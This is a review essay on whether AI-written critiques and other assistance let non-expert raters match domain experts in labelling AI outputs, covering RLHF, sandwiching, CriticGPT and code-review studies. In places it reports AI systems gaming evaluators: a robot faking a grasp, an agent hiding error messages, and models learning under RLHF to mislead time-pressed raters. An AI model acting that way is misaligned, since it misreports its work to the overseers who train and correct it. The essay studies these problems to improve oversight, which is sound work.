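# Can AI Assistance Replace Domain Expertise in Human Raters?

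## What would it mean for assistance to replace expertise?

AI developers pay raters to judge the outputs of AI systems. A rater typically reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. Developers use large numbers of these records, called preference labels, to train and test their models. This works as long as raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can't do that for questions about tax law or drug interactions, and domain experts, meaning people with the training or practice to judge such answers unaided, are scarce and expensive. One proposed remedy is to give non-expert raters assistance, meaning anything a model shows a rater to help with the judgment. Whether assistance can replace expertise depends on the standard of comparison, and researchers have used several.

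### How a label becomes a reward

The usual way to train on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the researchers used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learned from the contractors' rankings, its scores don't reflect anything the contractors failed to notice.

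*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) sets out the rule for fitting such a model to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices.

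Suppose answer A is correct and plainly written, while answer B contains a wrong figure but reads better. If raters miss the error and split evenly, A and B get equal scores, and training does not discourage the mistake. If 70% of raters prefer B because it reads better, B's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training pushes the model towards answers like B. The 2017 method let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and it discarded the incomparable pairs, but this only protects against ignorance when raters are aware that they can't judge.

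Developers encountered the problem early. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. This simple form of assistance let the evaluators see the error without making them more skilled. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes the general case mathematically. In one of its examples, an agent runs commands on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log, so the agent can earn better ratings by hiding error messages than by leaving them in.

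There is less agreement on how much ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished whether an output is correct, whether a person short of time approves it, and how the reward model scores it. They trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. People also accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming.

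In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the study by Wen and colleagues. They found that the reward model on the reading task never received the story the questions were about, and that the trained model received so little of it that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they fixed this in one set-up and also switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The numbers from Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor estimate of what happens in normal training, but the fault is a fair illustration of the problem with uninformed raters, who can reward only what sounds right when they don't have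 the source text.

### What the help can consist of

Forms of assistance differ in how much of the judging they leave to the rater. A critique is a model's written comment pointing to a specific flaw, such as a wrong unit in a calculation. The rater doesn't have to find the flaw but must still decide whether it is real. Search results and quoted evidence supply facts from which the rater must draw a conclusion. An explanation with a verdict supplies both a conclusion and the reasons for it, and a rater who can't check the reasons can only decide whether to trust the model.

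Debate is meant to make that decision easier. Two models argue for different answers and the rater judges, in the hope that each side will expose the other's false claims. But debate also puts the side with the wrong answer under pressure to find the most compelling evidence for it, as *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) points out. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

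Another approach splits the task into parts. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the model divides a question into subtasks, answers those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to the rater. The subtasks can leave out the main question. They cite earlier work on spotting deceptive AI behaviour in which the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

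Experimenters also combine these forms. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three candidate answers with a short rationale for each. They randomised the order and left out the model's confidence to make raters less inclined to defer to the model's top answer. The loosest form of help is plain conversation, in which the rater questions a chatbot, rephrases the questions, and looks for inconsistencies.

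### Four accuracies and three claims

Evaluating any of these methods requires four accuracy figures, all measured on the same items: the non-expert alone, the non-expert with help, the expert alone and the model alone. Comparing the first two shows whether assistance helps. Comparing the assisted non-expert with the expert shows whether assistance closes the gap between them, and comparing the assisted non-expert with the model shows whether the team does better than the model alone.

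None of these claims implies another. Suppose assistance raises non-experts' scores from 55% to 75%, while experts score 85% and the model alone scores 80%. Assistance helps, but the assisted non-experts still score below both the experts and the model. If the experts instead score 75% and the model 90%, the assisted non-experts match the experts, but a developer who wanted correct labels would do better to use the model's answers alone.

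Research on people working with AI, most of it outside the rating of AI outputs, shows how much the first and third claims can differ. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI. On average, it found augmentation without synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating successor, found the same pattern with far more data. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the team averaged 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI. Results varied a great deal between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task. They also don't compare non-experts with experts, which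 a test of replacement would require.

### Where the rater is right

Even with all four accuracies in hand, something is missing. Let p be the model's accuracy, q1 the rater's accuracy on the items the model gets right, and q0 the rater's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong. Then

accuracy = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0

Shi and colleagues report both q1 and q0 for this reason. The second, q0, is accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong, where a person's judgment can add something the model lacks.

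Take an invented case with 1,000 items and a model that gets 800 of them right, so that p = 0.8.

| Who judges | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy | Model errors caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert alone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Non-expert with help | 95% | 30% | 82% | 60 |
| Expert alone | 82.5% | 70% | 80% | 140 |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |

Measured by overall accuracy, all three claims are true. Help raises the non-expert from 60% to 82%, two points above both the expert and the model. But the assisted rater catches only 60 of the model's errors, half as many as the same rater caught without help and fewer than half as many as the expert. The last row also describes a person who always agrees with the model, and who would match the expert's 80% without exercising any judgment.

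The comparison also depends on p. If q1 and q0 stay as they are in the table, the assisted rater is more accurate than the expert when the model's accuracy is above about 76%. The expert leads by 76% to 63% when the model is right half the time, but the assisted rater leads by 92% to 82% when the model is right 95% of the time. An experimenter could therefore change the result from "falls short of experts" to "beats experts" by choosing items that the model gets right more often, even if the raters caught the same share of its errors.

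Overall accuracy still matters, because the expert in the example rejects 140 correct answers, and those labels do damage too. But a developer who wants labels that agree with the model can get them from the model at very little cost. The two sets of mistakes also affect training differently. Of the assisted rater's 180 mistakes, 140 fall on items the model also gets wrong, compared with 60 of the expert's 200. These shared mistakes teach the reward model to approve the model's existing errors, whereas scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels.

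### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The first definition is a little too broad for the question of expertise, because a rater who would have got the item wrong anyway loses no accuracy by accepting incorrect advice.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower test, in which people answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. It counts over-reliance only when the first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. Someone who starts out wrong, receives correct advice, and keeps the wrong answer has under-relied. This definition of over-reliance is the useful one here because it identifies the cases in which AI advice led someone to abandon a correct answer.

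Counting how often raters agree with the assistant is not enough to measure over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that agreement lumps together people who followed the advice and people who had reached the same answer by themselves. Recording raters' answers before showing them the advice solves this problem, but it may also reduce the over-reliance being measured, since Shi and colleagues suggest the same step as a possible remedy.

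The alternative is to give the same items to raters with and without help and compare q0. In the invented example, q0 falls from 60% to 30%, and Shi and colleagues found that it also fell with both forms of help they tested. This comparison shows only the net effect, so if help corrected some answers on items the model got wrong and spoiled others, it would not show how many of each there were.

### Sandwiching

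Testing whether non-experts can manage without experts requires a task for which someone knows the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into a research programme. The model is more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any input from experts, including material that experts wrote beforehand. The experts only score the result at the end.

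Bowman and colleagues take an example from Cotra in which a language model has learned from more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken medical writing. People with no medical training try to get the model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Once they are convinced they have succeeded, clinicians check the result. If the participants were wrong, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time without a clinician's check, because no one will be able to act as the expert once models outperform the best specialists.

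In their own experiment, which used exam questions and reading comprehension, Bowman and colleagues loosened the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing tests with known answers in place of experts. The second change makes experiments much cheaper, but it also leaves the experts' accuracy out of the comparison. Such a study can show that assistance helps, or that a person and the model together beat the model alone, but it can't show that assisted non-experts match experts unless someone measures the experts separately.

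A study can also create non-experts artificially. In the reading task, participants were non-experts because they had only five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words. A good result there is weaker evidence about medicine or law, where the rater lacks years of training.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Most studies of assistance score raters against reference answers fixed in advance by experts or a test, and those answers contain mistakes too. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and based on experts or curated answer keys. That threshold is sensible, but it still allows enough errors to distort q0. If 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the model appears to fail on 200 items, then in the worst case half of those apparent failures are errors in the reference answers. A rater who correctly sided with the model on those items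 would be scored as over-relying on it.

A preference label covers more than correctness, since a rater choosing between two answers also weighs tone, length, caution and the purpose the answer should serve. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. One of the eight datasets that Shi and colleagues used has 800 items that ask which of two replies in a conversation is better. The reference answer is the choice of the person who took part in that conversation. There may be no specialist knowledge for assistance to supply on such an item, because the rater is trying to predict another person's preference, here without the earlier parts of the conversation.

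## Do model-written critiques help raters find errors in text?

The case for giving raters critiques rests on the assumption that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compare such flaws to bugs in a program, which are easier to verify than to find. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting is a video game. The story ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve", so a rater who skimmed past this can confirm the critique in seconds.

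There is some direct evidence that judging other people's reasoning is easier than starting from nothing, though it seems to hold at least for a syllabus the judges had once studied. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 people with bachelor's degrees. On school mathematics questions of moderate difficulty, people working alone got 66% right, people who judged two earlier answers got 83%, and people who also saw two such judgments got 91%. Part of the gain comes from pooling several people's work, since a majority vote among five people working alone reached 82%. Judging also took as long as answering, about 15 minutes per question.

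A critique is of little use to a non-expert rater when judging it takes the same knowledge as judging the answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes an AI-written criticism of a paper on simulating molecules. According to the criticism, a central calculation can break down when the simulation's inputs become too similar, and it supports this with quotations from the paper, the code and the software's documentation. A non-expert can find all three quotations and confirm that they are genuine, but still not know whether the problem matters in practice.

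Even specialists found such criticisms slow to check. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, matched to papers by subfield, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviewers, or almost ten minutes per criticism. A limited grasp of the subfield's methods was one of the main reasons AI criticisms were wrong. Non-expert raters would have trouble catching such mistakes because they don't know those methods either.

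### The 2022 summarization experiment

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of critiques at OpenAI. They trained language models to imitate critiques written by hired raters, then gave the models' critiques to raters from the same pool. The task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Raters read a summary, consulted the passage as needed, and listed as many flaws as they could. The passages were up to 3,840 tokens long, or somewhat under 3,000 words.

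Six raters worked on each question, three with critiques and three without. Those with critiques saw up to eight, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, or from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. Saunders and colleagues describe the number of model critiques that assisted raters adopted as comparable to the number of flaws that unassisted raters found. That implies that roughly two-thirds of an assisted rater's list came from the model, and that assisted raters wrote only about half as many flaws of their own as unassisted raters did. Presumably they would have found some of the adopted flaws anyway. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

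A longer list isn't necessarily better, because a rater may accept a critique that is wrong. The deliberately misleading summaries make it possible to check this, since their writers knew what the flaw was. Unassisted raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time and assisted raters 45% of the time (each ±5 points). Saunders and colleagues describe this as 50% more often, although the two percentages suggest an increase of about two-thirds. Raters shown eight critiques still missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

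The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each listed flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws listed by unassisted raters and 71% of those listed by assisted raters. But assisted raters listed more flaws, so the numbers of real and false flaws both rose. Real flaws went from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and false flaws, calculated from these figures, went from about 0.23 to 0.39. Each false flaw penalizes a summary for something it got right.

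The critiques also lowered the raters' overall scores. On summaries from the model, unassisted raters gave an average of 5.6 out of 7 and found some flaw in 54% of cases. Assisted raters gave 4.9 and found a flaw in 78%. It's hard to say which average was more accurate, because there was no independent measure of the summaries' quality. The largest increase in flaws found was in minor ones. In one randomly chosen sample, the model wrote five different critiques of a summary about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, and all five were about the spelling of "principals". A rater who sees a list like that might lower the score over something trivial.

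The weakest result came from the task closest to ordinary preference labelling. Before settling on flaw-finding, Saunders and colleagues had raters compare answers, and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques made individual raters significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Raters worked faster with help, but the researchers dropped the set-up because detecting an effect took too much labelling.

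None of this tests whether critiques can replace expertise. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task wasn't hard for their raters, who needed up to about ten minutes for it and had the full passage, so the critiques made up for limited attention rather than missing knowledge. The researchers hoped to move on to harder tasks with more objective answers, and OpenAI later did so with CriticGPT, a model that critiques code.

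### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A critique can help only with flaws that the model can put into words. The models in the 2022 experiment could also perform the simpler task of estimating the probability that a summary contained any flaw. Saunders and colleagues call this discrimination, and they asked whether it detected problems that the critiques left out.

The researchers had a model write two summaries for the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first method kept the summary that the model gave the lower probability of having a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and the summary with the less serious problem was kept. Raters then assessed the chosen summaries. The difference between the two methods' results is the gap between discrimination and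 critique. If the first method selects better summaries, the model's probabilities carry information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

Discrimination did better than critiques on topic-based summarization, and the gap was roughly the same for larger and smaller models. Showing the person eight critiques per summary helped, but still seemed to fall short of discrimination. On artificial tasks with exact answers, discrimination did better on a type of logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Critiques can do better because that method includes an outside check on whether each critique is valid, which discrimination lacks.

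The gap limits how much critiques can help a rater. Suppose a summary leaves out the main reason for a court's decision. The model assigns the summary a high probability of being flawed, but its critiques mention only a misplaced comma. An assisted rater sees the comma, finds nothing else wrong and gives a high score, and training on that score rewards the omission. Saunders and colleagues worry about this outcome in particular. The developer could also show the rater the probability, but it doesn't come with an explanation that the rater could check.

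It's less clear how much of the gap is knowledge that better training could turn into critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a particular contractor's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be flawed. That would improve its probabilities without giving it anything useful to tell a rater. They also measured quality on the summarization task by asking people, even though they ran the experiment because people tend to miss flaws.

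### Raters with some training: answers about climate change

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) studied a subject where background knowledge matters more. Their 32 raters all had at least an undergraduate degree in a field related to climate or the environment, though this included social scientists whose studies had touched on the subject. Candidates completed a tutorial and had to pass an admission test on three flawed answers. These raters fall between non-experts and domain experts, so the study can't show how critiques would affect people without such training.

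The raters judged short answers on eight qualities, including tone, accuracy, completeness and treatment of uncertainty. GPT-4 wrote a critique for each. For the qualities concerning content, the researchers also gave GPT-4 Wikipedia passages and told it to quote them word for word when it disagreed with the answer.

To check whether critiques led raters to real problems, the researchers wrote 30 questions and answers, each with one issue from their list. Three raters judged each item without critiques and three with them.

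| Issues found by | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three raters | 83% | 93% |
| A majority | 60% | 77% |
| All three | 33% | 43% |

The main result is the middle row, which amounts to 23 issues instead of 18. With only 30 items, chance could plausibly produce a difference of five. The improvement at all three levels is encouraging, but the rows describe the same judgments, so they aren't separate confirmations. The test also had no flawless answers, so an assistant that complained about everything would have done well, and the test would not have measured how often raters accepted false complaints. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that critiques may have wrongly convinced some raters.

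One of their example screens shows how hard such complaints can be to assess. The question is how much cows contribute to climate change, and the answer gives livestock's share of emissions. The critique is that the answer omits ways to reduce those emissions, with two quotations from Wikipedia as support. The quotations may well be accurate, but the question wasn't about reducing emissions. The rater in the example marked the critique as unhelpful. Across the study, raters who found a critique unhelpful tended to score the answer higher, which Bulian and colleagues take as a sign that raters weren't following the critiques blindly. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that raters rejected the right critiques.

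The critiques also affected ratings that people made later without them. Raters who had never seen a critique gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.49 out of 5 for accuracy, while raters with critiques on screen gave 3.67. Raters who had seen critiques only on earlier items gave 3.86, much closer to the assisted score. The same three groups gave average completeness scores of 4.32, 2.61 and 3.30. Across the four qualities concerned with content, the drop in scores among raters who had seen critiques only on earlier items was about half to three-quarters as large as the drop among raters with critiques on screen.

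Bulian and colleagues suggest that these raters had learned from the critiques. If so, a developer might need critiques only for a training period. But the raters may equally have just become harsher, and these answers had no reference ratings to show which scores were right. Either way, using raters who have already worked with the assistant as an unassisted baseline would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it is.

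### Do the gains persist with newer models?

Developers have since replaced the models used in both experiments, and critiques have improved. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found their model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

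*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports a similar advantage for AI critiques of behavioural experiment designs, which received average ratings of 2.31 and 2.44 in two versions of the system, compared with 1.53 for human critiques. Four of the researchers did the rating themselves, and their agreement was still low after two rounds of practice. Raters with less knowledge therefore probably can't tell quickly which critiques are good.

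Better critiques don't guarantee better ratings, and fewer recent studies have tested the people who use critiques than the critiques themselves. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested people using AI answers to harder mathematics questions and to reading questions from an exam for English majors, both too difficult for most of their participants. Participants first worked alone, then saw two AI answers, then AI critiques of those answers, and then AI critiques of the critiques. The AI systems were two sizes of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba.

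| Test and model | Alone | With AI answers | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Critiques added between 2 and 8 points, and the further layer of critiques reduced that gain. If each test had 64 questions, like the earlier ones, the gains from critiques equal two, one and five questions. People with critiques were still 5 to 9 points more accurate than the models' own critiques, so they weren't simply copying them. Wen, Lou and colleagues did not compare these people with experts, and the models they used are also old now. Neither this experiment nor the two studies of critique quality repeats the 2022 comparison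 with a current model, so we don't know whether that gain in flaw-finding would be larger or smaller today.

Showing raters the same critique may make their ratings more alike, an effect that would matter more as critiques become more persuasive. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission after reading the same AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread may be due to chance, since these were different people judging a single submission, but it is what one would expect if a shared critique directs everyone to the same issues. Collecting several labels per item would then do less to cancel out individual mistakes.

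## Do model-written critiques help people review code?

After the summarization experiment by Saunders and colleagues, OpenAI turned to computer code, where it is easier to establish whether a critique is right. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize answers consisting mostly of Python code. It quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. The people who tested it came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, so the study shows how critiques affected working raters. Those raters were also experienced programmers, which limits what the study can show about non-experts.

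### Planting bugs

A critique is hard to score unless you know what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, the original function makes several separate empty lists. The edited version makes a single list and refers to it several times, so a change to one entry changes them all. The program still runs, and its output looks right until someone edits an entry.

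The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team. They also used naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's answers that an earlier rater had caught and explained. These are more realistic but easier to find, since a person had already found each one. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, though they may not resemble models' own mistakes.

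A contractor compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without being told who or what had written each. The contractor also saw the description of the known bug and rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained an invented bug. In the final evaluation, nobody rated their own critique.

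Having a description of the bug made contractors' judgments much more consistent. They agreed far more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about its other qualities. On ordinary low-rated answers, which came with no description, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Raters doing normal labelling have no such description, so they will probably judge critiques less reliably than the contractors in this evaluation did.

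McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, like InstructGPT, but on contractors' overall ratings of critiques. They also tried training only on answers without inserted bugs, and the resulting critics did much worse on automated tests. They suspect that contractors' ratings were too inconsistent when there was no known bug to look for.

### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lets a developer choose the balance. The procedure makes the model begin a comment by quoting part of the code, generates four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It extends those two with further comments and repeats the process for four rounds, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the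 candidate with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. Across the four settings tested, CriticGPT's critiques averaged two to five quoted passages. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best preference labels, because finding out would mean collecting labels and training a model separately for each one.

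The right balance depends partly on who has to check the comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of showing someone a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has an even chance of being correct, a correct one saves an hour, and a false alarm wastes 20 minutes on top of the time spent checking. If checking takes 10 minutes, the comment saves the reviewer 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. If the reviewer doesn't know the library and needs 40 minutes to check, they lose 20 minutes on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why a critic tuned for experts could work poorly for other reviewers.

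Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks used to train code-writing models, where no person has to read each warning.

### What CriticGPT added

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time on naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did. Contractors had chosen many of these bugs because they were hard for a model to find, which makes the result more impressive, but CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs of this kind.

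In the team condition, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques covered the clear and severe problems about as well as CriticGPT's own, and much better than those of unassisted contractors. Unassisted contractors invented the fewest bugs, followed by assisted contractors, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, in that order. McAleese and colleagues show these rates in bar charts without exact values, but they describe the critics' rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as "still quite high".

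So the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted comments from the draft and less often added any. The team's critiques contained fewer invented bugs than model-written critiques of similar coverage, but they were no more popular than the model's. Contractors preferred the team's critiques to unassisted human ones 60.4% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from CriticGPT's 62.8%.

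OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post announcing the work, says that people with help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This means that another contractor preferred the assisted critique 60% of the time, not that assisted contractors found 60% more bugs or labelled 60% of answers correctly. The post also acknowledges that raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug, but it doesn't give the rate, which a developer would need to estimate over-reliance.

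McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The critic probably found many missed errors, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had objected to. There were also no reference answers, so a convincing false critique would have counted as a success.

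The study complicates the finding by Saunders and colleagues that a model can detect flaws it can't explain. McAleese and colleagues trained models to classify whether code had been tampered with, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases. For code, at least, a model can sometimes explain a bug that a model trained only to detect tampering misses.

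### Why experienced programmers missed bugs

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes writing each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because those tasks were broken or not in English. These contractors were not laypeople, and they had ample time and resources, so the study provides little evidence about whether critiques would let people who can't program judge code.

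McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why contractors did worse than the models. They give three reasons, in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments when they had no help. They sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Some of the inserted bugs were also hard to spot.

If this order is right, CriticGPT mostly made up for limited thoroughness and only partly for missing expertise. But the order is the researchers' impression, and they didn't count how many bugs each reason explained. They also didn't test it by giving some of the tasks to specialists in the relevant libraries, though they say that some people could surely outperform the models. Expertise does matter in code review generally. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which it was the most important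 factor in finding defects.

### What a reviewer has to know to judge a critique

Using a good critique can take a lot of knowledge, as one of the published examples shows. The task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code works out the file's full path and uses the function startswith to check that the path begins with "/safedir". According to CriticGPT's critique, a user could get around this check with a similarly named directory or with a symlink, which is a file that redirects to another location. Its suggested fix is to use the function commonpath, "or a more robust method".

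The problem with similar names is easy to confirm. The path /safedir_old/passwords.txt begins with "/safedir" but leads to a different directory, and a reviewer hardly needs to know Python to see that. The problem with symlinks is harder to confirm, because the reviewer has to know that the function ChatGPT used to work out the full path doesn't follow symlinks. A link inside /safedir to a file elsewhere would therefore pass the check.

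The reviewer needs the same knowledge to judge the suggested fix. The commonpath function compares whole directory names, which solves the /safedir_old problem, but it doesn't follow symlinks either. A reviewer who accepted the critique and switched to commonpath would fix only one of the two problems and might well think they had fixed both.

Invented bugs can be as technical as real ones. In another example, CriticGPT reviewed a person's code for encrypting and decrypting messages. It warned that the code throws away a tag that shows whether anyone has altered the message, which is a real weakness. It also warned that the code imports an encryption library as Crypto instead of the "preferred" name, Cryptodome. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments on this code is invented, but they don't say which. The naming complaint is more likely to be invented, because Crypto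 is the library's normal name and Cryptodome belongs to a separately installed edition. A programmer who had never used the library would have no reason to doubt one warning more than the other.

### Choosing between two programs

An appendix to the CriticGPT study describes an experiment that is closer to preference labelling and measures accuracy directly. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times, until they had one solution to each problem that passed its tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct. They couldn't run the code, but some saw a model-written critique of each solution.

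Contractors did slightly better with the critiques, but the improvement could easily have been chance. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so they had plenty of room to improve. Saunders and colleagues found a similarly weak result when raters compared answers instead of listing flaws.

McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early version of the critic without the search procedure. A current model might do much better, particularly with more attempts. Still, this is the study's only experiment that scored people's choices against known answers, and it provides no good evidence that critiques made those choices more accurate. The researchers mostly assume that finding more bugs leads to better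 labels, but acknowledge that a critic could also introduce consistent biases into the labels, which might make the trained model worse.

### Starting from an automated review

The best controlled experiment from outside OpenAI is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience completed 72 reviews of short Java or Python programs. The researchers had inserted 48 problems into these programs, ranging from wrong logic to duplicated code and misleading documentation.

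Developers reviewed each program under three conditions. Some started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every inserted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told developers that it was automatically generated. This third condition shows what would happen if a tool found everything.

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
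|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review didn't help developers find more of the inserted problems, which independent developers rated as the most serious ones. It led them to report more problems overall, but the extra ones tended to be minor. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted problems on average, so developers who started from them added very few. In one problem that GPT-4 missed, a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8 instead.

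Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept an average of 89% of the problems it reported and looked less widely for others. Excluding the problems they kept, they found about 4.7, compared with 7.7 for developers without help. Together, they commented on 371 different lines of code, while developers who wrote reviews from scratch commented on 484.

Neither kind of review appeared to save time, not even the complete one. The differences in the table aren't statistically significant, so they don't show that the reviews slowed people down. Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of a saving to the time it takes to read and check each comment.

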